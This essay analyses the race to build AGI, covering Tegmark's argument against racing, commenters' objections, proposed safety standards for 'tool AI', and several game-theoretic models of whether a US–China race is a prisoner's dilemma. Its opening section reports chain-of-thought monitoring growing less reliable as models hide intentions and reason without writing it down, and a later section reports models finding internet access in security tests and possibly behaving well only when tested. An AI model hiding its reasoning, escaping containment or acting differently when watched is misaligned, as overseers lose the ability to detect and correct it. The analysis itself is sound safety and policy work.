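Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will extend what they have learned to new situations, so developers have to observe what the models do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out while working through a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions.

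This method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Zvi Mowshowitz was more alarmed than Pachocki. In a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, he told readers that the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, should frighten them (Mowshowitz, 2026).

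However, there is evidence that alignment can improve while capability rises. Pachocki reports that Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which he credits to long-running work at OpenAI. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*, OpenAI's own safety assessment describes stronger safeguards against harmful actions and additional monitoring of Astra's behaviour, but also a significant increase in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

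It is harder to say whether alignment is improving fast enough. Pachocki gives no figures for the improvement, and he warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough. If a new model is much more powerful than the previous one, the gap between alignment and capability can still widen even though the new model is better aligned. And since Astra is harder to monitor, it is harder to tell whether a model like it has better values or has become better at hiding bad ones.

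Alignment research often depends on capability research, which is another difficulty for Tegmark. Reading the chain of thought became possible only once companies had built models that reason in writing, and Pachocki says that concrete advances in alignment have generally been tied to broader progress in AI. If so, researchers who stopped at today's models might learn less than Tegmark hopes. But they could still learn a lot from existing models, which nobody fully understands, and Pachocki also wants companies to slow down. He hopes that AI will do much of the alignment research. That would help a great deal if people could check its work, but he says their ability to do so is weakening.

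The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports a modest version of the premise, which is that alignment and monitoring are not good enough for much more capable systems built at full speed. Experts' forecasts differ on whether this will still be true when AGI arrives.

### Objections under the essay

Noosphere89 suggested that some people prefer to race because they think lasting authoritarian rule is much more likely than extinction. Tegmark answered that even those people would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thinks the United States and China would both do better to build powerful AI that they can control. In his view, neither would have an incentive to try to conquer the other, because each could still destroy the other with nuclear weapons.

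Another commenter wrote the relation between the two fears as a formula. If a government could only make its rule permanent with an AGI that people control, then:

P(lasting authoritarian rule) = P(lasting authoritarian rule | control) × P(control)

Suppose two people agree that lasting authoritarian rule is 80 per cent likely if humans keep control of AGI, but disagree about alignment. One thinks humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, so she puts the overall risk of authoritarian rule at 72 per cent. The other thinks the chance is 10 per cent, so he puts the risk at only 8 per cent.

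Neither the formula nor Tegmark's answer covers the risk from controllable AI that falls well short of AGI. Amodei fears mass surveillance and armies of drones, and a government might be able to run both with such AI. A dictator would want AI that he can control. Tegmark later wrote that controllable tools would even suit a country that aspired to economic and military dominance. Nuclear weapons may protect democracies from such a country, but they would not protect the people who live in it.

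A different objection comes from people who expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory and test it before release. They think the danger comes mainly from deployment, so they can race to build AGI and decide later whether to use it. Evidence that nobody could deploy it safely might not stop them, because they would still want to have one to study before a rival did. The commenter who described this view pointed out that the more dangerous they believe AGI to be, the more they will spend on getting it first, unless they also believe it would escape from the laboratory.

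Tegmark's essay contains part of an answer. He says that safety standards for the most dangerous technologies, such as biological work that could cause a pandemic, cover development as well as release, and that potentially uncontrollable AGI belongs in the same category. This argument only persuades someone who already doubts that such an AGI would be safe in the laboratory.

Such doubts have become more reasonable since 2024. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and LBC reports that models in recent security tests found ways to access the internet. One commenter proposed that a laboratory could start with very strict limits and relax them slowly, but this would slow down a company in a race. The laboratory would also need to know whether a model was behaving well only because it was being tested.

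A commenter, Akash, asked Tegmark what he would do if it became clear that China was refusing to cooperate and pursuing AGI as fast as possible. Akash thought the United States would then have to either race or hope that China changed course. Tegmark rejected the idea that restraint depends on an agreement. In his view, neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has any interest in letting one of its own companies build something that would remove it from power. Each should therefore stop uncontrollable AGI at home for its own sake, and once both had done so, they would want to stop it everywhere else. He says they haven't yet because a well-funded disinformation campaign has persuaded them that someone will work out how to control AGI in time. He compares this campaign to the tobacco industry's.

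Tegmark's reply doesn't cover what he would do if China's leaders went ahead anyway. If his premise is right, the United States would still gain nothing by racing, but its restraint would not save anyone either, and the government would have to find some way to stop China.

Another commenter doubted that self-interest works as simply as Tegmark thinks. A leader might accept some chance of losing control of AGI to avoid being taken over by the other side. Either country could also adopt strict standards for consumer products while its military worked on AGI in secret. Leaders would each stop without a treaty if they were sure that AGI would destroy them, but if they only think it might, each will want to know what the other is doing. The level of risk at which racing stops making sense depends on the payoffs.

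### Tool AI and the burden of proof

Tegmark proposes holding off on AGI while going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which he defines as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and AI work with promise for medicine that had just won a Nobel Prize. He thinks tool AI could provide almost everything people are currently excited about, so the drawbacks of waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be small compared with the risk of losing control for good.

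Each country would set national safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their products met them. More dangerous systems would face stricter standards, while AI tools no more dangerous than a hammer would face little or no regulation. For AGI, Tegmark wants numerical limits. He gives the failure rate of jet engines as below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and the meltdown risk of nuclear reactors as below 0.0001 per cent per year. Until a developer could give a comparable guarantee, AGI would be treated like a drug that regulators have not approved. National regulators would later harmonise their rules, and the United States and China would together press the rest of the world to adopt them.

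AI would fall far short of such a standard if Hubinger is right. His personal estimate, reported by LBC, is that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, ten thousand times the limit for reactors. The comparison is rough, because his number is a guess about the whole industry and engineers can calculate a reactor's risk much more rigorously, but he would have to be wrong by an enormous margin to close that gap.

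Noosphere89 thought that proofs of safety for AGI were out of reach and unnecessary, and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. They might still support a rule that developers must estimate the chance of their AI ending the world at below 1 per cent. The thread also mentions a bet on whether formal proof can be used to design three locks that nobody can open illegitimately, which is a much easier problem. The bet is due to be settled in 2027.

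A commenter called Gordon asked about arguments that tool AI only looks safer than other AI. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee would fail the standard and its developer could not release it. Gordon then objected that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing unless someone uses it, while Tegmark's definition covers an AI that acts entirely on its own as long as people can control it. Gordon concluded that "tool AI" is just a new name for safe AI, and that the proposal amounts to "build AI safely".

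Both have a point. The proposal can work as a rule about who has to prove what without assuming that anyone has solved alignment. Medical regulators don't know how to cure most diseases, but they can refuse to approve a drug that hasn't passed its trials. The objection is stronger against Tegmark's promise that tool AI will bring nearly all the benefits. Some narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are easy to control, but it is much less clear that general assistants would meet the proposed standard. One commenter asked where OpenAI's o1-preview would fit, since nobody seemed able to give a confident numerical guarantee for it, and doubted that tool AI could deliver so much if the standard excluded language models.

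That problem has grown. If Pachocki is right that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, a strict quantitative standard would probably exclude Astra and other models that companies now sell. Regulators could relax the standard for systems that seem less dangerous, as Tegmark's tiers allow, but they would have to use the same unreliable tests to judge how dangerous each system is. His proposal would mean giving up much more than he suggested in 2024, though someone who accepts his premise should think that worthwhile.

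Tool AI could also help people build AI that is not a tool. When a commenter raised this, Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" and allow more limited ones. In 2026, developers already routinely use AI to build AI. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Even an obedient coding assistant can therefore shorten the time left for alignment research. Another commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to make AGI possible on personal computers in about ten years, and said governments would then have to inspect or confiscate those computers. If that is right, governments could not enforce a two-decade pause without very intrusive surveillance.

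The phrase has since become popular with executives who are building AGI. In November 2026 Amodei criticised unnamed "AI CEOs" who repeat that AI should be just a tool without doing anything different in their own products, according to The Straits Times. Under Tegmark's definition, the slogan would commit them to demonstrating control before release.

### Two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (October 2025), Tegmark divides the community into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members think that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes the race because it expects superintelligence to escape control, cause extinction or lead to tyranny.

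Tegmark used a public statement from the same year to tell the camps apart. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Tegmark says he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction. Tegmark concedes that working for an AI company doesn't settle which camp someone is in, and mentions an employee who would have signed but feared for their career.

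He also says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards. Amodei no longer fits this division well, since he now supports mandatory testing but still wants democracies to stay ahead.

An OpenAI employee replied that the statement was too vague to turn into law, because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what counts as working on it as opposed to AI in general. The employee expected a ban to drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. A supporter answered that the statement does not have to lead to a law, citing the 1975 moratorium on some genetic engineering, which scientists observed voluntarily.

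Someone who leans towards Camp A complained that the other camp has no realistic politics, since it wants a treaty far wider in scope than any existing one while Russia is fighting a major war in Europe and China is threatening an American partner. They would take the proposals more seriously if they resembled New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, or the nuclear deal with Iran. They also doubted that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, because researchers could learn from systems just short of it. Only this last point directly challenges Tegmark's premise. The others are about whether anyone can stop the race, and someone could accept them and still agree with him about how it would end.

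*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark's post, gives this possibility more weight. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The same person can support both. The author believes that Plan 2 gets far more money, so an extra donation may do more good if it goes to Plan 1, even if Plan 2 is more likely to succeed. Another commenter listed reasons for hesitating over a pause: a longer pause would be more likely to break down, and governments may not agree to one until they have seen a frightening demonstration. Some people would therefore race to build the demonstration, show it to world leaders and then use their lead to work on safety. This plan has the same weakness as the sealed laboratory, because the developers would have to keep the system under control while demonstrating it.

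Several readers of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* disliked being asked which side they were on. One commented that it was fine to point out a major disagreement but harmful to make people think of themselves as members of a faction. The worry seems reasonable, since people who have publicly joined a side find it harder to change their minds about alignment.

In November 2026, the week Anthropic's shares began trading, Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories and reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond. Anthropic could say that stopping alone would leave the race to less careful companies. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded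 the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, partly answers this in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He asks Anthropic to stop its own drive towards self-improving AI immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

The signatories do not all share Tegmark's reasons. They include Guillaume Verdon, whom Tegmark named in 2024 as a prominent supporter of letting smarter AI replace humanity.

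## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma? Three analyses of the payoffs

Tegmark's readers wanted to know what the United States should do if China raced anyway. The answer depends partly on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, in which an agreement to hold back is more likely to succeed. Three sets of authors have analyzed the payoffs. Two of them reach more similar results than their titles suggest, since one title implies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the other that it isn't.

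### Going faster at everyone's risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. A country accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of A. The other gets B for using the AGI once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 50 per cent.

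Accelerating also brings a harm, c, which covers loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and war between great powers. Both countries suffer it if either one accelerates. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but suffers c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game with the bakeries.

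Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a 25 per cent chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then raises the expected prize by 0.25 × 80, or 20 points. The table gives one country's expected payoffs when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
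|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 70 | 50 |
| **Its rival accelerates alone** | 30 | 10 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |

With the lower cost, accelerating is better whatever the rival does (70 against 60, and 50 against 30). With the higher cost, a country does better to keep to the baseline if its rival does (60 against 50), but to accelerate if its rival accelerates (30 against 10). In both cases, if both countries accelerate, each still has a 50 per cent chance of coming first, so each has incurred c for no gain.

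A small increase in the risk of catastrophe is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. If each country would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, ten times the value of coming first, an increase of just two percentage points in the risk from racing would bring c to 20. The report's title therefore describes only half of its result. Abraham and colleagues write that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but that their incentives could favour cooperation if both believe the opposite.

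The model covers how fast to build AGI but leaves out the choice not to build it. It assumes that someone always finishes and that AGI built at the baseline pace carries no extra penalty. Tegmark would reject both assumptions, since he thinks AGI built at a moderate pace could also escape control. A defender of Amodei could object that the baseline country might never catch up, although a low value of B would account for that.

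The model also assumes that the countries suffer the damage c even if the more careful one finishes first. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because it improves a country's chance of winning without adding to the damage. Suppose instead that the damage came only from an AGI whose maker had accelerated. A careful country with a 25 per cent chance of winning would then have a 25 per cent chance of preventing it. With the prizes above and c above 80, it would do better to stay careful even against a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list a related limitation, that the danger might be greater if both countries accelerated than if one did.

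They relax another assumption, that countries choose only once. In a longer version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Both start at the baseline pace, and if either one breaks the arrangement, both accelerate from then on. Write p for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and C, D and F for what a country earns in such a round if both keep to the baseline, if both accelerate, and if it accelerates alone. Their condition for keeping the arrangement can then be rearranged as:

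c + (p / (1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses through a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains by moving first. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table, with c at 10, and suppose that C is 2, D is 1 and F is 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 78 and breaking it about 64. If the chance is 80 per cent, keeping it is worth 60.5 and breaking it about 67. So an agreement could hold while AGI seemed distant and collapse when it seemed close. The model keeps the chance constant, but real governments would probably see it rising, and a government that expected the agreement to collapse later would have less reason to honour it now.

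In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the second RAND paper, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The outlook improves only in the last version, which adds the accumulating risk of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. This risk could create the conditions for cooperation, much as a high c does in Abraham and colleagues' analysis.

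Leaving shared danger out of the payoffs practically guarantees a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In the formula, safety work only slows a country down, so whoever does more of it falls behind. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Some leaders may well think that way, but the formula can't show whether they should, because it would rate a country as very secure even if it won the race and then lost control of its AI.

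### Why a state might prefer that nobody builds it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman ask whether states should build superintelligence at all, a question the RAND model leaves out. They grant the assumptions they think the case for racing needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should be afraid to race.

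Their first reason is the risk of war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader could finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and nobody would need to beat it. The leader might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because the comfortable lead meant to allow time for safety work would also give China the strongest reason to attack.

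They decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would threaten the state that built it along with everyone else. To get that far ahead, a state would also have to improve its system too fast for rivals to copy it or interfere, which would leave its own researchers equally little time to work out how to control it. Even if the researchers succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so the United States might beat China and stop being a democracy.

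Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. (Their table fits this description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, holding back would be best whatever the other state did.)

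With these payoffs, a state needs little trust in its rival to prefer holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, it expects 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r) from racing. Holding back is better whenever r is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman say that a state needs less confidence as the gap in payoffs between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

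The necessary confidence also depends on how tempting it is to race alone, so that is not quite right. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing would still be 9 points, but a state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth 11, even complete certainty about the rival would not justify restraint.

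Katzke and Futerman can treat racing alone as unattractive because they assume that states want only to survive, and such a state gains nothing from superintelligence if nobody else is going to build it. But the people who want to race have other aims too. Amodei hopes that powerful AI will cure diseases and that democracies will use their lead to isolate dictatorships, and Chinese leaders may have ambitions of their own. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about survival, which a supporter of the entente could reject while still agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous.

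Even a state that cares only about survival may decide to race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as at least as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds, because building carries the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse that decision, even if the United States still did not fully trust China.

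### How much danger is enough?

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong tried to calculate how much risk would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The post is partly a reply to Aschenbrenner, who thought that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because one side could easily break out of it. It is also a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and firing it are the same act. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

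In the post's model, winning with an aligned AI is worth W and losing to one is worth −W, because the winner takes something from the loser. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of D. If neither builds, both get 0. With d as the chance that the winner loses control, a country that races alone expects:

(1 − d)W − dD

If this is above 0, racing alone is better than mutual restraint and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below 0, the game is an assurance game. The threshold between the two is d = W / (W + D). For a country that thinks doom is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if the country thinks doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if 99 times as bad.

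This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose. A country whose rival holds back cannot lose the race, so fear of losing gives it no reason to break an agreement that the rival is keeping. The post makes this point against Ash, and it is a good one, but that fear matters again as soon as the country doubts that its rival will hold back. Suppose that victory is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be 62 per cent sure.

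Countries near the switching point need much more assurance than that. With the original penalty for losing and an 11 per cent chance of doom, the game is already an assurance game, but a country should hold back only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will too. Passing the switching point makes an agreement possible in principle, but two governments that have spent decades spying on each other may not be able to reach that level of confidence.

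The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and infers that the heads of the AI companies should think cooperation with China is possible. That depends on how they weigh doom against victory, since someone could believe in a 10 per cent risk and still value victory very highly. A commenter pointed out that the winner might get to shape the entire future, and that a leader might hope to escape death from old age. The author answered that company executives might well be thinking about longer lives, but most government decision-makers are not.

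Some arguments against racing show less than they seem to. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think and less likely to bring a decisive advantage, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because it is now only as good as restraint when the rival holds back. But racing is still better when the rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but this result depends only on that order.

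### A worked example

In all three analyses, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. An example invented for this report helps to show when this is true. Suppose the United States assigns a value of 1 to getting AGI first and controlling it, 0 to anyone losing control, v to China getting AGI first and controlling it, and m to neither country building it. If both race, the United States finishes first with probability w, and the winner keeps control with probability q. If only one races, it keeps control with probability Q.

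In this example, w is 0.5, v is 0.2 and m is 0.7, so the two countries are equally fast, a world under Chinese AGI is bad but better than one that has lost control of AGI, and a world without AGI is fairly good. The table shows what happens for three views of how hard AGI is to control, assuming that China's payoffs mirror the American ones.

| Payoff to the United States | Formula | q = 0.9, Q = 0.95 | q = 0.3, Q = 0.5 | q = 0.1, Q = 0.5 |
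|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | q(w + (1 − w)v) | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| **The United States races alone** | Q | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **China races alone** | Qv | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Neither races** | m | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Game** | | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is always best |

If control is easy, the United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China holds back (0.95 against 0.70) or races (0.54 against 0.19). Both countries therefore race and get 0.54, although each would get 0.70 if both held back. If control is difficult, the United States does better to hold back if China does (0.70 against 0.50), but to race if China races (0.18 against 0.10). With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than about 29 per cent likely to do so.

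In the last column, a second racer cuts the chance of control from 50 per cent to 10. The United States now does better to hold back even if China races, because a 50 per cent chance that China controls its AGI is worth 0.10 and a desperate contest only 0.06. Similarly, the LessWrong author found in a discussion with a reader that mutual restraint can be the only equilibrium if the risk is high enough and a misaligned AI built by the loser could also cause doom.

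If China holds back, racing is the best reply when Q is greater than m. If China races, racing is the best reply when q(w + (1 − w)v) is greater than Qv. If both conditions hold, racing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If only the second holds, it is an assurance game. If neither holds, restraint is dominant. If only the first holds, each country wants to do the opposite of the other, so the game is chicken. Abraham and colleagues find chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but in their model a second racer adds no danger.

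The second condition is very easy to meet if a second racer makes no difference to the chance of control. When q equals Q, the chance of control cancels out of both sides, leaving w + (1 − w)v > v. This simplifies to w(1 − v) > 0, which is true whenever the United States has some chance of winning and prefers its own victory to China's. The result holds for any chance of control above zero. At 1 per cent, racing against China is still better than holding back (0.006 against 0.002), although mutual restraint would be worth more than a hundred times as much as either. The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a related case, in which countries race even though they expect to lose by it.

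This explains why none of the three analyses finds that a country should hold back alone. The chance of doom in the LessWrong post and the shared cost in the RAND model are the same with one racer as with two. In the example from *The Manhattan Trap*, Chinese domination is as bad as loss of control, so v is zero. A country that considers the two equally bad has nothing to lose by joining a race that has already started, no matter how much its entry adds to the danger.

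With v at 0.2, the United States should stay out of a race against China only if joining would reduce the chance of control to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. With v at 0.5, it should stay out if joining would reduce that chance to less than two-thirds of what it would otherwise be. So two people who agree completely about alignment can disagree about racing because one is more afraid of a Chinese victory.

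### What the example means for the slogans

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the first column reasonably well. There, the winner usually keeps control, and a country that holds back alone gives up a great deal. But racing is the best choice only for a country acting alone. Both countries would gain from an agreement that punished cheating.

The "suicide race" fits the second and third columns. In the second, Tegmark is right that both countries lose by racing, but a supporter of the entente is also right that America should race if China is certain to. Tegmark's slogan is an argument for stopping alone only in the third column, where joining the race destroys most of the remaining chance that anyone keeps control.

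Tegmark has another reply for the case in which AGI is almost impossible to control, whoever builds it. Joining the race then has a slightly higher payoff, but even a small chance of influencing China outweighs the difference. With a 1 per cent chance of control, joining gains the United States 0.004. If holding back raised the chance of China doing the same from zero to just 1 per cent, holding back would be worth about 0.009 and racing 0.006. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this kind of influence. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is that certain. They also think that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

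Both slogans are about what happens if someone builds AGI, so it is easy to overlook m, the value of a world where both sides hold back. A person who expects AGI to end most diseases, or who thinks some third country will build it anyway, will set m below 0.7. If m were 0.4, the middle column would become a prisoner's dilemma even though the danger had not changed. Tegmark's promise that tool AI can deliver most of the benefits therefore matters to his case more than it might seem, because it keeps m high.

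### If the two sides judge the risk differently

So far we have assumed that both countries hold the same beliefs about control. Abraham and colleagues assume this too, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. If beliefs differ, one optimistic government is enough to make both countries race. Suppose the United States believes the first column and China the second. The United States will race whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the United States will race, so it races too.

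If the cautious government instead believes the third column, it stays out and the optimist races alone. If the cautious government is right about the danger, the world then has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control instead of 10 per cent. But the government building AGI thinks it is easy to control, and will probably spend less on safety than the cautious government would have.

Two cautious governments can also end up racing by mistake. If both believe the second column but each thinks the other believes the first, both will race and get 0.18 instead of 0.70. They cannot correct this mistake just by announcing that they are worried, because a government that intends to race has reason to say the same. Its payoff rises from 0.54 to 0.95 if its rival holds back. Each government would need to see the other give up something that a racer would keep, or be able to check what the other is doing.

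Evidence about the danger can change the game in either direction. A frightening accident might move an optimistic government from the first column to the second, where an agreement could hold without penalties. Good news about alignment might do the reverse. If the two countries were already racing, this would raise their payoffs from 0.18 to 0.54. But if both had been holding back, the same news could lead them to race, and they would end up with 0.54 instead of 0.70.

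## "Racing to the Precipice": how competition lowers safety investment

In the games above, each country decides only whether to race, and racing adds a fixed amount of danger. In practice, a developer in a race also decides how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later models of AI races build on theirs. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

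### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

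A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the losers, where e is their "enmity" towards the winner. If e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, where a controlled Chinese AGI was worth 0.2 to the United States, American enmity would be 0.8.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so both are measured in the same unit. If complete safety, which has a value of 1, would delay a team by 20 months, a two-month lead in capability counts as 0.1.

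Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. It would then get a payoff of almost s − Δ, whereas it gets (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worth the extra risk if:

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

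With an enmity of 0.5 and the same 20 months, a leader two months ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 50 per cent instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 40 per cent, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. A leader eight months ahead chooses 80 per cent safety, and one ten months ahead chooses complete safety.

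This supports Amodei's view that a longer lead allows more caution. But the leader in the model knows exactly how far ahead it is and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, so it spends its entire lead on safety. A real government would probably be reluctant to do that.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only that of the leader's closest rival. The more that rival minds losing, the less safety the leader can maintain. If the rival's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, a leader who is eight months ahead can maintain only 40 per cent safety instead of 80. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept his terms would therefore make an American lead safer, if China believed it. His wish to weaken autocracies from the inside would have the opposite effect.

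A long lead may also give little protection against a rival that uses a dangerous technology before it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide when to deploy such technologies. In the model, a state that is behind may deploy before catching up if it is capable and the rivalry is bitter, but it waits if the rivalry is moderate or if it isn't very capable.

### Rivals, enmity and information

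Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers s by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and the teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

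The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

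Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Extra teams usually increase the danger, mainly because the leader is then likely to have a closer rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

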